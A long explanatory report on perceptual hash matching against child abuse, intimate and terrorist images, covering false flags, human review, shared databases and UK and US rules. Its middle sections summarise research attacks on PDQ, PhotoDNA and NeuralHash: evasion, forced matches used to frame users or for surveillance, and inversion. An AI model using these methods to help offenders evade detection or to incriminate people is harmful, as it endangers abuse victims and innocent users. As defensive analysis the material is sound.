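Human review did not prevent the mistake, because an explicit photograph of a child doesn't show why a parent took it. Google's head of child safety said reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's pictures. They had also found an older video in his account of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video but thought it was probably an innocent family moment.

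San Francisco police obtained warrants for everything in Mark's account, including his searches, location history and messages, and concluded that no crime had occurred. A Houston detective cleared Cassio after seeing his messages to the paediatrician. Google still refused to restore either account. Mark lost more than a decade of emails and photographs, along with his phone number, which he needed to receive security codes for other accounts. He considered suing but decided it wasn't worth the cost of about $7,000. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* reports that neither man got his account back. A mother in Colorado recovered hers after four months, once the newspaper raised her case with Google.

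Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021, and nobody outside the company knows how many of those decisions were wrong. Two cases are too few to establish the classifier's error rate, but they show the harm a false flag can do when the company ignores the police's conclusion.

A classifier's false positive can also cause false hash matches if the image is added to a shared list. NCMEC's staff add the hashes of newly found abuse images to a list that they share with companies, and they had counted both men's sons among the potential new victims of 2021. If they had also listed the medical photographs, other services would have flagged any copies. The newspaper doesn't report that this happened, but Mark's wife feared it would and deleted the pictures from her phone.

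### How much people should check

Twenning and colleagues note that human review of every match is expensive and hard to scale. If a moderator needs ten seconds per picture, the 10,000 daily flags in the 90% precision example take about 28 hours of work, or three to four shifts. The 109,000 flags in the 8% example take about 300 hours, or 38 shifts. In both cases the moderators see 9,000 harmful images a day. Hash matching was meant to spare people from looking at the same abuse images again, and checking every match gives up much of that benefit. Review also exposes innocent users' private pictures to strangers.

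Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) concerns adult intimate images rather than CSAM. It accompanies a measure, in force since 30 September 2026 according to Ofcom, under which certain services should use hash matching and have moderators review an "appropriate proportion" of the matches. Ofcom sets no percentage. A service should generally check more if it has set the threshold to favour recall, or if it uses unverified hashes. It may check less if it has good evidence that its matches are reliable and a delay would leave someone's intimate image online. It should also consider how a wrong decision would affect the user, for example by restricting their account or cutting off their advertising income, and how quickly it could reverse that decision. Ofcom doesn't list the effect on moderators of viewing the images among these factors.

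The first time an unverified hash produces a match, the code requires the service to review the picture before deciding whether it is illegal. Software may do this review if it can tell whether the picture is intimate. For later matches, and for verified hashes, a service with enough confidence in its system may remove the content without individual review.

Graham Smith, a lawyer, criticised an earlier version of this approach in SCL's *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures* (2025). He argued that two similar services could reach completely different conclusions, and users couldn't predict which lawful posts they might lose, because Ofcom gave no number for acceptable false positives or for the share of detected content that people should review. Ofcom had accepted that the effect on free expression could vary significantly between services.

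The final measure has no such numbers either. A fixed review percentage would probably work badly, since the same detector can have 90% precision on one platform and 8% on another. But Smith's objection still applies to the outcome, because Ofcom could have let each service decide how much to review while limiting the share of removals that turn out to be wrong.

Ofcom expects services to find out how often their hash matching is wrong. They should recheck samples of flagged content and look at content the software missed, for example after user complaints. They should reconsider the balance between precision and recall at least every six months and keep a written record of how they chose it. Sampling takes far less work than reviewing everything. If a service checks 400 randomly chosen flags and finds 40 false ones, it can estimate its share of false flags as 10%, give or take about three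 percentage points. A random sample of 100 from Amazon's 1.1 million detections would most likely have contained no CSAM.

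## Deliberate evasion and forced matches

The errors described so far are accidental, but some people may cause errors deliberately. Someone who shares abuse images may alter a listed picture so that it looks the same but no longer matches (evasion). Someone who wants to incriminate another person or disrupt the system may alter a harmless picture so that its hash comes close to a listed one (a forced match). Someone who obtains a hash may try to reconstruct the original picture from it (inversion).

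The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, they know how the algorithm works. In a black-box attack, they can only submit pictures and see the results, which may be full hashes or just "match" or "no match". An attacker who sees no results can still usually evade PDQ by cropping the picture or adding a border, as the tests of ordinary edits showed. Laboratory attacks are designed to leave the picture looking almost unchanged. To force a match, the attacker also needs a listed hash as a target, but not the picture it came from.

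### Evasion

In 2022, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye attacked PDQ and four simpler hashes in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, using only the hashes that the software returned. They tried to disguise 10,000 ImageNet photographs from each algorithm and failed with only one, against aHash. They evaded PDQ even at a threshold of 90 of the 256 bits, about three times the recommended figure. At that threshold, 73% of the photographs needed only changes that the researchers considered imperceptible.

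In 2024, Madden and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion, that PDQ, NeuralHash and PhotoDNA are all robust. They attacked 100 photographs, with at most 5,000 queries for each and a limit on how much the picture could change. They counted an evasion only if at least 30% of the hash changed. Their best attack succeeded on 1% of pictures with PDQ, 28% with NeuralHash and 92% with PhotoDNA. The PhotoDNA result is hard to reconcile with their conclusion.

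The test also made PDQ look harder to evade than it can be in practice. It required a change of 30% of the hash, which is 77 bits for PDQ, so it counted a copy 40 bits away as a failed evasion, even though that copy would get past a platform that used a threshold of 31 bits. The limit on queries is realistic for someone who can test pictures only by uploading them to a service. Someone with the software on their own computer has no such limit, and Jain and colleagues used up to 8 million queries on a picture.

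PhotoDNA has since become much easier to attack. In *Squint Hard Enough*, Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023) disguised a photograph of a boat in less than an hour, using only "match" and "no match" answers. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) worked out a mathematical description of the algorithm that let them evade detection in seconds or minutes on a laptop, with success rates at or near 100% and little visible change to the image. Their attacks also include forced matches and inversion. According to the trade site CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of these attacks work on the version now in use.

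These researchers ran their attacks on their own computers. Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *It's Not What It Looks Like*, tested live services and had moderate success in fooling the image search engines of Google and Yandex. Failed attempts on a search engine carry little risk, but someone who repeatedly uploads abuse images to a platform that scans for them could be reported to the police.

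### Forced matches

In *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (2020), the Facebook researchers Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer altered photographs until they had exactly the same hash as unrelated ones. They attacked three simple hashes and six based on neural networks, using 2,000 pairs of pictures per test. They had full knowledge of each hash, and between 94% and 100% of attempts succeeded, depending on the hash. They described the changes as minuscule, but the altered pictures scored only about 0.6 to 0.76 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, so some changes were probably visible.

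Apple announced NeuralHash in August 2021. Within weeks, a developer had extracted the algorithm from Apple's phone software and another user had produced two different pictures with the same hash, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). Struppek and colleagues then showed that imperceptible changes were enough to force a match, as Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel recount in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*.

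Forcing matches took more work with PDQ and PhotoDNA. Prokos and colleagues tried it on 30 random pairs of photographs, which took three to four hours per pair. They succeeded with all 30 pairs for PDQ and, using the best version of their attack, with 27 for PhotoDNA. But they counted anything within 90 bits as a PDQ match, and a platform with a threshold of 31 would ignore a picture 88 bits away. They could also produce exact PDQ matches for every pair by running the attack longer, but this added heavy visible noise. Pictures altered to match under PhotoDNA deteriorated only slightly, even when the match was very close.

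Madden and colleagues required a forced match to come within 10% of the target hash, which for PDQ is slightly stricter than the recommended threshold. Under their limits on queries and distortion, no attack succeeded on any of the three algorithms.

In *Atkscopes*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) present a single method for both evasion and forced matches that works on PDQ, PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and pHash. They report higher success rates with less computation than earlier attacks. With PhotoDNA, Deryck and colleagues can force exact matches as quickly as they can evade detection, and they say that the pictures still look good.

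Some harmless pictures match without any alteration. In 2026, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. They found 12 cases where clearly different photographs had identical NeuralHash values, and 270 after they blurred the pictures heavily. An equally large set of pictures without people produced none. Microsoft hasn't published PhotoDNA's threshold, so the researchers tried two from earlier research. The stricter one produced one false match, and the looser one produced 32. Apple reproduced all the NeuralHash results, and the researchers confirmed that the PhotoDNA results hold for the version in use.

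The European Commission has said that PhotoDNA's false positive rate is no more than 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel trace this figure to an estimate by Hany Farid, who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft, and note that he did not explain how he arrived at it. They found one false match among the roughly 20 billion pairs formed by their face photographs. One case is too few for a precise estimate, so this result is compatible with the Commission's figure if the Commission also meant single comparisons. But at a rate of 1 in 20 billion comparisons, a service that compares every upload with 10 million hashes would wrongly flag about 1 face photograph in 2,000.

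### What someone could do with a forced match

The simplest use of a forced match is to incriminate someone. The attacker sends an innocent-looking picture, the victim stores or forwards it, and the service flags the victim's account. A human reviewer will normally see that the picture is harmless. The danger is greater where a service acts on a match without review, as Ofcom's code for intimate images sometimes allows.

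An attacker could also flood the reviewers. Zhang and colleagues describe someone who posts altered pictures anonymously and lets unsuspecting users pass them on. A service could limit the extra work by recording each exact file as harmless after its first review, so a serious attack would need many different pictures.

Governments could use forced matches for surveillance. In another scenario from Zhang and colleagues, a government alters a picture that criticises it so that the picture matches a listed abuse image. It circulates the picture and uses the resulting flags to identify the people who share it. The hash list contains nothing improper, so an audit of the list would not expose the scheme. An audit could also miss a manipulated entry. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer consider an attacker who alters a picture that belongs on the list so that it has the same hash as a harmless one. Once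 an analyst correctly lists the bad picture, services flag every copy of the harmless one. Platforms hold only the hash, so they can't see what went wrong.

### Recovering a picture from its hash

If a hash list leaked and attackers could reverse the hashes, they might expose abuse victims. Microsoft said that nobody could reconstruct a picture from its PhotoDNA hash. Madden and colleagues trained neural networks to reconstruct pictures from PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash hashes. The networks failed on varied photographs. They partly succeeded only with PhotoDNA, which has by far the longest hash, and only on handwritten digits and celebrity faces, whose layouts are very regular. Nobody could have recognised the people from the reconstructed faces.

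Deryck and colleagues can recover the rough shapes in a picture from its PhotoDNA hash, and they regard Microsoft's claim as disproved. Struppek and colleagues guessed what kind of thing a picture showed from its short NeuralHash value, and were right up to 52% of the time in some categories. On this evidence, a leaked list of hashes would reveal something about the pictures' composition and subject but probably not a victim's identity. That could change as reconstruction improves, and nobody can recall a list once it has leaked.

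### How well the defences work

**Secret algorithms.** Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer concluded that a service which wants guaranteed security must keep its algorithm private. Microsoft tried to keep PhotoDNA private from 2009, but working copies leaked in 2021, and researchers have relied on them since. An algorithm that runs on users' phones is even harder to hide. Replacing a leaked algorithm is slow because it means recomputing every hash on the list, and the original pictures may no longer be available.

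Server-side matching, in which the comparison happens on the company's servers, prevents attackers from inspecting the list or quietly testing pictures against it. This makes forced matches harder because the attacker needs a listed hash, although an offender who has a listed picture and the hashing software can compute one. It does less to prevent evasion, because an attacker with the software can measure how far a disguised copy's hash is from the original's and aim well past any plausible threshold.

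**Looser thresholds and longer lists.** A looser threshold might catch more disguised copies, but Jain and colleagues could still evade PDQ at 90 bits. They estimated that at this threshold, with a list of 100,000 hashes, WhatsApp would wrongly flag about 1.6 billion of the 4.5 billion images its users shared each day in 2017. At 30 bits, they estimated about 5 million. This second figure is probably too high, because it barely rises between 30 and 70 bits and is about the same for several different hashing algorithms. The most likely explanation is that ImageNet contains duplicates, which the researchers assumed it did not.

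Adding a disguised copy of a picture to the list would still leave many other disguised copies undetected. Jain and colleagues made 50 disguised versions of each of 100 pictures, and the hashes of versions of the same picture typically differed by about the threshold for a match.

**Several hashes.** Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer found that forced matches made for a neural-network hash rarely worked on a simple one, and vice versa, so they recommended combining the two types. Whether this helps against evasion depends on how the service combines them. Suppose an attacker can evade each hash 90% of the time, and the results are independent. If the service flags a picture when either hash matches, the attacker has to evade both and succeeds 81% of the time. If the service requires both to match, the attacker only has to evade one and succeeds 99% of the time. Requiring both makes forced matches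 harder, while accepting either makes them easier, so neither rule makes both attacks harder.

**A second check after a match.** Apple's plan, which it later abandoned, required pictures to match on two hashes. Vice's *Apple Defends Its Anti-Child Abuse Imagery Tech After Claims of Hash Collisions* reports that once an account had passed 30 matches on the first hash, a second, secret hash on Apple's servers would check the results. People would then review them. The cryptographer Matthew Green expected that forced matches would also be possible for whatever version Apple activated. He was probably right, but to incriminate someone, an attacker would have had to plant about 30 pictures that fooled both hashes, including the secret one, and then the reviewers. These checks are a strong defence against forced matches, but they don't prevent evasion, because a picture that doesn't match the first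 hash never reaches them.

**Random noise.** Madden and colleagues flipped 10% of the hash bits at random to make it harder for an attacker to learn from the service's answers. This cut the success rate of their best attack on PhotoDNA from 92% to 27%. With PDQ, however, flipping 10% of the bits would put even an exact copy about 26 bits from the listed hash. A threshold of 31 would then leave only about 5 bits for ordinary changes such as resizing.

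Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, compare many noisy versions of the upload and the listed picture, then take a majority vote on whether they match. They also alter each picture slightly before its owner publishes it, so that later copies are harder to disguise. Across eight neural-network hashes, including NeuralHash, the two measures together cut the success rate of white-box evasion from 98.6% to 11.8%, and of black-box evasion from 20.6% to 1.3%.

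Nobody can treat an abuse image in advance if an offender made and published it, so only the voting would help. Voting alone reduced white-box evasion to 43.8% but black-box evasion only to 18.0%. Voting also requires noisy versions of the listed picture. Platforms have only the picture's hash, so the keeper of the list would have to compute and share many hashes for each picture. Sun and colleagues did not test the standard versions of PDQ or PhotoDNA. For one of the eight hashes, the full defence raised the share of ordinary edits that escaped detection from 0.5% to 23.6%.

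### How common evasion is

Some offenders certainly re-share files as they received them, and defenders of hash matching can argue that many do. All the images that Amazon Photos reported in 2025 matched known hashes, so the people who uploaded them had not evaded detection. But a count of matches leaves out everyone who did evade detection, and it would be much the same whether they were 1% of offenders or half.

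The laboratory studies measure how often an attack works when a researcher tries it, not how often offenders try it. A platform could get a rough estimate by running a different detector on a sample of uploads that hash matching had cleared, then counting how many of the pictures it flagged were altered copies of listed ones. This would still miss copies that neither method detected.

Even if few offenders can disguise an image, many may benefit, because once one person has posted a disguised copy, others can share it unaltered. The copy will keep evading detection until an analyst finds it and adds it to the hash list. Someone who doesn't want a particular abuse image can avoid the list by generating a new one. Evasion attacks are therefore most useful for sharing existing images, many of which show real victims whom the lists are meant to protect.

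## Shared hash databases and the rules that require their use

Most platforms that use hash matching rely on hash lists that others keep. The IWF in Britain and NCMEC in the United States keep the main lists for CSAM. The British charity SWGfL runs StopNCII, a list for adults' intimate images, and technology companies share a list for terrorist material through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). A mistake on a shared list can affect every service that uses it, so it matters who adds entries and who checks them.

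### How a picture gets onto a CSAM list

IWF usually learns of a picture from a web address that a member of the public has reported or one of the charity's 17 analysts has found. Children can also report pictures of themselves through Report Remove, and CAID, a police database, supplies images that British police have collected. According to IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*, one of 14 assessors then looks at the picture and decides whether it breaks UK law. If it does, the assessor grades its severity from A to C and records the age and sex of each child. For videos, assessors record only the severity, partly to protect their own welfare. IWF's software then creates the hash. A quality assurance team of five, which reports to a different director, checks the grading.

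This human review keeps many lawful pictures off the list. In 2025, IWF assessed more than 600,000 images and videos from CAID and judged "a significant proportion" not to be criminal, often because they fell short of the legal threshold or nobody could be certain that the person was a child. If the 14 assessors reviewed all of these files, each handled about 43,000, or nearly 200 every working day, in addition to the material that IWF found itself.

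Services that take the list compare uploads with it and block matches. IWF's *All-time hash data* puts the list at 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, including 317,101 added that year. IWF also sends its hashes to CAID for police to use in investigations. If a picture is hosted in the UK, IWF sends the host a removal notice. If it is hosted elsewhere, IWF alerts the local hotline and police, and with their agreement it may also contact the host, according to IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists*. Until the picture comes down, members can block the page using a separate list of web addresses, which IWF checks every day.

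The process at NCMEC mostly starts with platforms, which US law requires to report suspected CSAM but not to search for it. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million files. Software recognises files that staff have already labelled, so analysts can concentrate on new ones. Analysts labelled 14.6 million files in 2025. Since 2023 they have classed more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated CSAM, equal to about 1% of the number of files labelled in 2025. Analysts review a picture at least three times before NCMEC adds its hash to the list it shares with companies.

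When a company finds a match, it reports the user to NCMEC, which makes the report available to police. In 77% of the 2025 reports, the user was outside the United States. A report may also contain pictures that nobody has seen before, which can be added to the list. NCMEC also asks hosts to remove pictures and repeats the request until they deal with it. In 2025 it sent more than 172,000 of these notices.

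The two lists overlap. IWF's *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery* (2019) announced that the IWF would share its hashes through NCMEC's platform. Stella Polaris' *NCMEC Hash Sharing Platform* names the Canadian Centre for Child Protection as a third contributor and says the platform carries both exact hashes and PhotoDNA signatures.

Sharing a video list is harder, because companies use video hashes that can't be compared. A known video could escape detection because the list held its hash in a format the company didn't use. Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* describes an industry project to fix this. NCMEC and Thorn first rehashed more than 220,000 known videos in formats that Google and Meta could use, and by the end of 2025 the project had covered more than 784,000 videos.

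### StopNCII: the victim makes the hash

People who ask for help with an intimate image may not want another stranger to look at it. With StopNCII, they select the image on their own phone or computer, where software computes the hash, and only the hash leaves the device, according to SWGfL. They can do this before anybody has posted the image, for example after a threat. If a partner platform finds a match, its moderators review the picture and remove it if it breaks the platform's rules.

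Nobody checks the picture when its hash joins the list, so someone could submit an embarrassing but lawful photograph of a politician and SWGfL would have no way of knowing. The first person able to notice would be a moderator at a platform where the photograph appeared. SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* reports that Meta plans to share hashes of intimate images it has already removed, and those entries will be better supported.

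StopNCII accepts deepfakes, but victims need a copy of the fake to hash it. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* points out that many fakes circulate in private groups or disappearing messages that victims can't see.

In November 2025, SWGfL said that StopNCII was protecting 2 million images, 97% more than in 2024, and had supported over 785,000 cases. Its partner list named 17 services, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X, Microsoft's Bing and several pornography sites. Google was not on the list, although StopNCII had launched four years earlier. In September 2025, Google had promised in *Developing a new partnership to combat non-consensual intimate imagery on Search* to start using the hashes within months. The dating app Bumble joined in December 2022, according to The Star's *Google plans partnership to fight nonconsensual images* (2025),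 but it is not on the November 2025 list.

NCMEC runs a similar service, called Take It Down, for sexual images of people taken before they were 18. In 2025 it received more than 130,000 submissions covering over 273,000 images and videos. The service is separate from the US law of the same name.

### GIFCT: companies write the list

A GIFCT member that finds a terrorist video on its service can add the video's hash to the shared database, with labels for the type of content and the group behind it. Other members check their content against the database and can record whether they agree with the labels, according to GIFCT. Members don't exchange user data. A match doesn't oblige a member to remove the content. GIFCT's *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* describes members reviewing matches under their own terms, so a news site and a gaming platform could reach different decisions about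 the same clip.

The companies have had more trouble agreeing on what counts as terrorist. At first they accepted only material connected with organisations on a UN Security Council sanctions list. Nearly all the hashes therefore concerned groups such as al-Qaeda, the Taliban and Islamic State, as GIFCT (2021) acknowledged. Three manifestos popular with white supremacists did not qualify, although they were widely recognised as terrorist propaganda. GNET (2021), GIFCT's academic research arm, published an argument that relying on the UN list could bias the database even if the list were fair, because the database would leave out attackers who belong to no sanctioned organisation, however violent.

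GIFCT has since widened its criteria to include attackers' manifestos, terrorist groups' branded publications and content made by the perpetrators of an attack that triggers its emergency procedure, according to its *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022). It activated that procedure seven times in 2024 and 14 times in 2025. Seven companies joined GIFCT in 2025, including TikTok, Snap and the AI developer Anthropic, according to its *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

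The table compares the four databases. The GIFCT total comes from GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2024* (2025).

| Database | Who decides what goes on it | Size | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWF | The charity's assessors | 3.2 million hashes (end of 2025) | 54 members (2025) |
| NCMEC | The charity's analysts | 12.1 million hashes (end of 2025) | 78 companies (end of 2025) |
| StopNCII | The person in the picture | 2 million images (November 2025) | 17 services (November 2025) |
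| GIFCT | Member companies | 408,000 distinct items (2024) | Member companies |

### Activity and harm

These figures mostly measure activity. A list may grow because offenders are sharing more, because more victims have heard of it, or because staff have cleared a backlog. Its size also depends on what the organisation that keeps it counts. Tech Against Terrorism's *Understanding hash list sizes* says that the organisation's archive of 53,990 files has enabled it to hash 213,512 pieces of content.

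The number of reports is no better as a measure. According to The Record, NCMEC has complained that big technology companies "regularly tout" how many they submit. NCMEC notes that Amazon's 1.1 million reports in 2025 included no actionable information about offenders or victims. Tech Coalition's *2025 Annual Report* counts 317 "mileposts" that its member companies advanced that year. These are improvements in company practice, counted regardless of their effect on children.

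Participation figures are a little more informative, since a hash list can't protect anyone on a service that doesn't use it. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report to NCMEC, but only about 300 sent reports in 2025, and 78 use its hashes. IWF has over 200 members, and 54 of them subscribe to its hash list. Some of the others may have no uploads to check.

How often matching succeeds is harder to find out, but NCMEC's figures on duplicates give a partial answer. Of the 29.4 million images companies reported in 2025, about 15.5 million were repeats, as were 19 million of the 26.3 million videos. Hash matching probably found many of these. But the repeats also show how long known pictures can keep circulating. Images of one child have appeared in submissions to NCMEC more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. A fall in repeats could mean that offenders were sharing less, that they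 were disguising more pictures, or that companies had stopped looking.

Removal figures come closer to measuring harm. NCMEC reports that images and videos came down an average of 2.6 days after it sent a notice. That average probably excludes failed notices, which NCMEC lists separately. According to SWGfL's *Preventing and Responding to Intimate Image Abuse*, its Revenge Porn Helpline reported 20,841 images for removal in 2025, and 94% of the content was down by publication. Both organisations are well known to platforms, so a victim who reports an image alone may fare worse.

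### The X audit and the Take It Down Act

Researchers can test this by posting an image, reporting it as an ordinary user would, and timing the response. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) describes such an audit of X by Qiwei Li and colleagues. They uploaded 50 AI-generated nude images of people who don't exist, to avoid exposing real victims. Posing as the people shown, they reported 25 images as non-consensual nudity under X's own policy and 25 as copyright infringements. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others within three weeks.

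The sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. If X acted on even one in eight nudity reports, the probability of 25 failures in a row would be about 4%. Li concludes that X responds to legal pressure and ignores its stated policies. That is reasonable, but an established copyright process may also simply be faster. Copyright is still a poor remedy for victims, because it normally belongs to whoever took the photograph, and it may be unclear whether anyone owns the copyright in a deepfake.

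The audit took place in 2024, before the Take It Down Act gave platforms a federal duty to act on nudity reports. From 19 May 2026, websites and apps that host users' content must remove real or AI-generated intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty, with civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The commission has set up a complaints website and sent companies warning letters, Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act’s Notice and Removal Requirements Enter into Effect* reports.

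The Act doesn't require platforms to join a shared database. A platform can find identical copies with a cryptographic hash, but this would miss a cropped or recompressed copy. The duty also applies to each platform separately, so a victim has to make a new request to every platform where the image appears. Li points out that survivors still have to search for their own abuse, document it and watch for its return. StopNCII relieves them of some of this work, but only on partner platforms.

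Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, checked 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026. By the deadline it had found some way to report intimate deepfakes on all of them except Apple's App Store. Several of the reporting processes were awkward to use. Bluesky, for example, listed deepfakes under "Adult content" and accepted reports only from people who were logged in. Indicator did not check whether the platforms removed anything, and nobody seems to have published a test of removals under the Act yet. Repeating the X audit would be a good start. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* also urges companies to include Take It Down figures in their transparency reports.

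Such figures would also need to include wrongful removals. Pfefferkorn told Indicator that the short deadline, large fines and legal immunity for good-faith mistakes encourage platforms to remove whatever someone reports. She worries most about trans people, sex workers who post consensual material, and political speech. President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the law himself because nobody was treated worse online than he was. Pfefferkorn also expects uneven enforcement, with few consequences for companies close to the administration, particularly X. Meta says it supports the Act and had complied for several months before the deadline.

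### Ofcom's measure on intimate images

The US law requires action when a victim complains, while Ofcom's measure is meant to stop known images from being posted again, with no new complaint needed. In June 2025, when UK codes already recommended hash matching for CSAM, Ofcom consulted on extending it to intimate images of adults. After the prime minister promised rapid action in February 2026, Ofcom fast-tracked the decision and announced it on 18 May.

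The measure covers services where users can share images and the risk of intimate image abuse is high, if they are mainly pornography sites, store or share files, or have more than 700,000 monthly UK users. It also covers large services at medium risk. According to the *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments to the Illegal Content Codes of Practice* from DSIT, the UK technology department, the measure covers large general search engines whatever their level of risk. On user-to-user services, it applies only to images that users share publicly, not in private messages.

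A service in scope should check the images it already holds within a reasonable time. It should check new ones before people in the UK can see them, or as soon as practicable afterwards. Under Ofcom's code, if the service's moderators find an abusive image that is missing from the database, the service should try to have it added. This could make the database more useful against deepfakes, since a moderator may see a fake that the victim has never found.

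Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) says that services should use a database "equivalent to or better than" StopNCII. The law firm Wiggin explains that they should use a third-party database unless their own meets this standard. Whether it does may be difficult to judge, because the code specifies "a significant number" of original items, regular updates and good security, but no minimum size. For example, if a platform has 500,000 hashes that its moderators have verified, Ofcom will have to decide whether that list is better or worse than StopNCII's 2 million, most of which nobody has checked.

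The measure is formally a recommendation, while the legal duty is to take proportionate steps against illegal content. A service that follows the code counts as having met that duty, but one that does something else must show that its approach works equally well. Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had until 30 September and could face fines of up to 10% of global revenue if they broke the law. It also plans to consult by the end of the year on code changes to reflect a new UK requirement to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours.

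Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reports the early results of a programme that began on 9 September. By 26 October, Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two adult sites, which it did not name. Several services were installing StopNCII's system, while several others had blocked visitors from the UK instead.

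Blocking UK users reduces the number of British people who see the images, which is the main aim of the UK law. It helps British victims much less, because the images stay online for everyone else and people in the UK can get round the blocks with a VPN. Ofcom says it is monitoring the services that do this. If many more services block UK users, the number of compliant sites could rise even if none of them removes any images.

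Ofcom expects the measure to "materially reduce" intimate image abuse on the services that adopt it. That is plausible for re-uploads of listed images. But DSIT concedes a lack of robust quantitative evidence about the measure's effects, and Ofcom relied heavily on the severity of the harm to victims. Refuge, a domestic abuse charity, welcomed the decision and wants the government to make Ofcom's wider guidance on women's safety enforceable as well.

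### Who checks the lists

Outsiders can't easily audit a CSAM list, because in most circumstances it is illegal for them to view the pictures. IWF and NCMEC instead check their own work, IWF through a separate quality team and NCMEC through three reviews. These are serious precautions, but neither organisation's figures include an independently measured error rate. A government could authorise an outside body to check a random sample, much as the UK plans to authorise a few organisations to test AI models. If the body found no mistakes in 3,000 entries, it could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 were wrong. On a list the size of IWF's, that could still mean up to about 3,000 wrong entries.

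GIFCT worked with START, an American research consortium on terrorism, on recommendations for making its database more transparent and accurate. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* said that GIFCT would implement them throughout 2025. Members can challenge one another's labels, but the people whose posts match can't see those labels. GIFCT's *What is the hash-sharing database?* (2022) says that each company decides how to use the hashes. Protection against one member's mistake therefore depends on how carefully the others review matches.

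For intimate images, Ofcom recommends StopNCII, uses it as the benchmark for other databases, and has partnered with SWGfL, the charity that runs it, to share evidence on what works. SWGfL knows the subject better than almost anyone, but it also tells platforms that StopNCII is the most efficient and effective way to meet their obligations, so Ofcom should get its evidence on how well StopNCII performs from somebody else.

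About 50 organisations and individuals commented on Ofcom's proposal. DSIT singles out their concern that unverified hashes could lead services to flag pictures that are not intimate image abuse. Ofcom's review rules for unverified hashes are meant to guard against this. Relying on these reviews is probably better than making victims send in their pictures, which would deter many of them. But the accuracy of the list then depends on moderators at dozens of companies, and a malicious entry stays on it until someone posts the picture.

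Another worry is scope creep, where the keepers of a list gradually extend it beyond the material that justified it. In October 2025, IWF began grading some lawful pictures as "exploitative". The category includes sexualised pictures just below the criminal threshold, pictures of people who are probably but not certainly children, and ordinary pictures of children who also appear in circulating abuse images. Staff put more than 72,000 images in it in just over two months. IWF developed the category for internal use but intends to share it with industry, and suggests that platforms could block such images. NCMEC already offers companies a separate list of exploitative images.

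IWF argues that these pictures contribute to the exploitation of children even when no single image is criminal. The argument is strong for known victims, since offenders may collect a child's holiday photographs alongside the abuse images. But IWF's definition covers lawful pictures "in the appropriate context", and a hash contains no information about context. The same holiday photograph would also match if it were in the family's cloud storage. Keeping these hashes on a separate list at least lets a platform treat a match as a reason to look more closely, without deleting the picture or reporting the parents.

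## Detecting newly generated images that no database holds

A hash list contains only pictures that somebody has already found, so how much it can prevent depends on how often people post the same picture again. Suppose people post a picture n times in all, and its hash reaches the list after the first k postings. If matching then catches a share r of the later copies, the largest share of postings it can block is

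r × (n − k) / n

when n is greater than k, and zero otherwise. The table uses a recall of 95%.

| Times people post the picture (n) | Blocked if listed after 5 postings | Blocked if listed after 1 posting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 94% |
| 20 | 71% | 90% |
| 6 | 16% | 79% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

These are upper limits, because some services don't check the list. Listing a picture sooner helps most when people post it only a handful of times, but it can't help if they post it only once.

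Before image generators, people who wanted an abuse image usually had to find an existing one. Now they can generate a new one, which moves postings towards the bottom of the table and gives analysts more pictures to assess. If 1,000 postings consist of ten pictures posted 100 times each, analysts assess ten pictures and matching blocks about 900 postings. If all 1,000 postings are different pictures, analysts have to assess every one because matching blocks none of them.

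Matching still finds old photographs as well as before. It also finds widely shared generated images once an analyst has added them to the database. But newly generated images reduce the share of all harmful posts that matching can stop, by an amount that depends on how much of the traffic used to be repeats.

### How concentrated re-sharing was

Google has estimated that about 90% of the imagery it reports to NCMEC is already known from hashing, according to NCMEC's *Minimum Child Safety Measures for Online Platforms*. If 90% of all uploaded abuse imagery were also known, a matching system that caught 95% of known images would stop about 86% of the total. It would stop about 48% if only half were known.

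The 90% figure is Google's own estimate, and NCMEC doesn't say when Google made it, so it may not predate image generators. It also covers only the pictures Google reported, a sample biased toward known pictures because they are the easiest to find. If Google caught 95% of known pictures but only 20% of new ones, every 90 known and 10 new pictures it reported would correspond to about 95 known and 50 new uploads. Known pictures would then be about 65% of uploads.

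In NCMEC's count for 2025, just over half of the reported images and 72% of the videos were repeats. This count has the same bias, and it isn't evidence of a decline from Google's 90%, because it covers every reporting company and counts repeats differently. Nobody seems to have published how often people re-share generated abuse images in particular, which is the number required for the formula.

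### What can be used instead of a list

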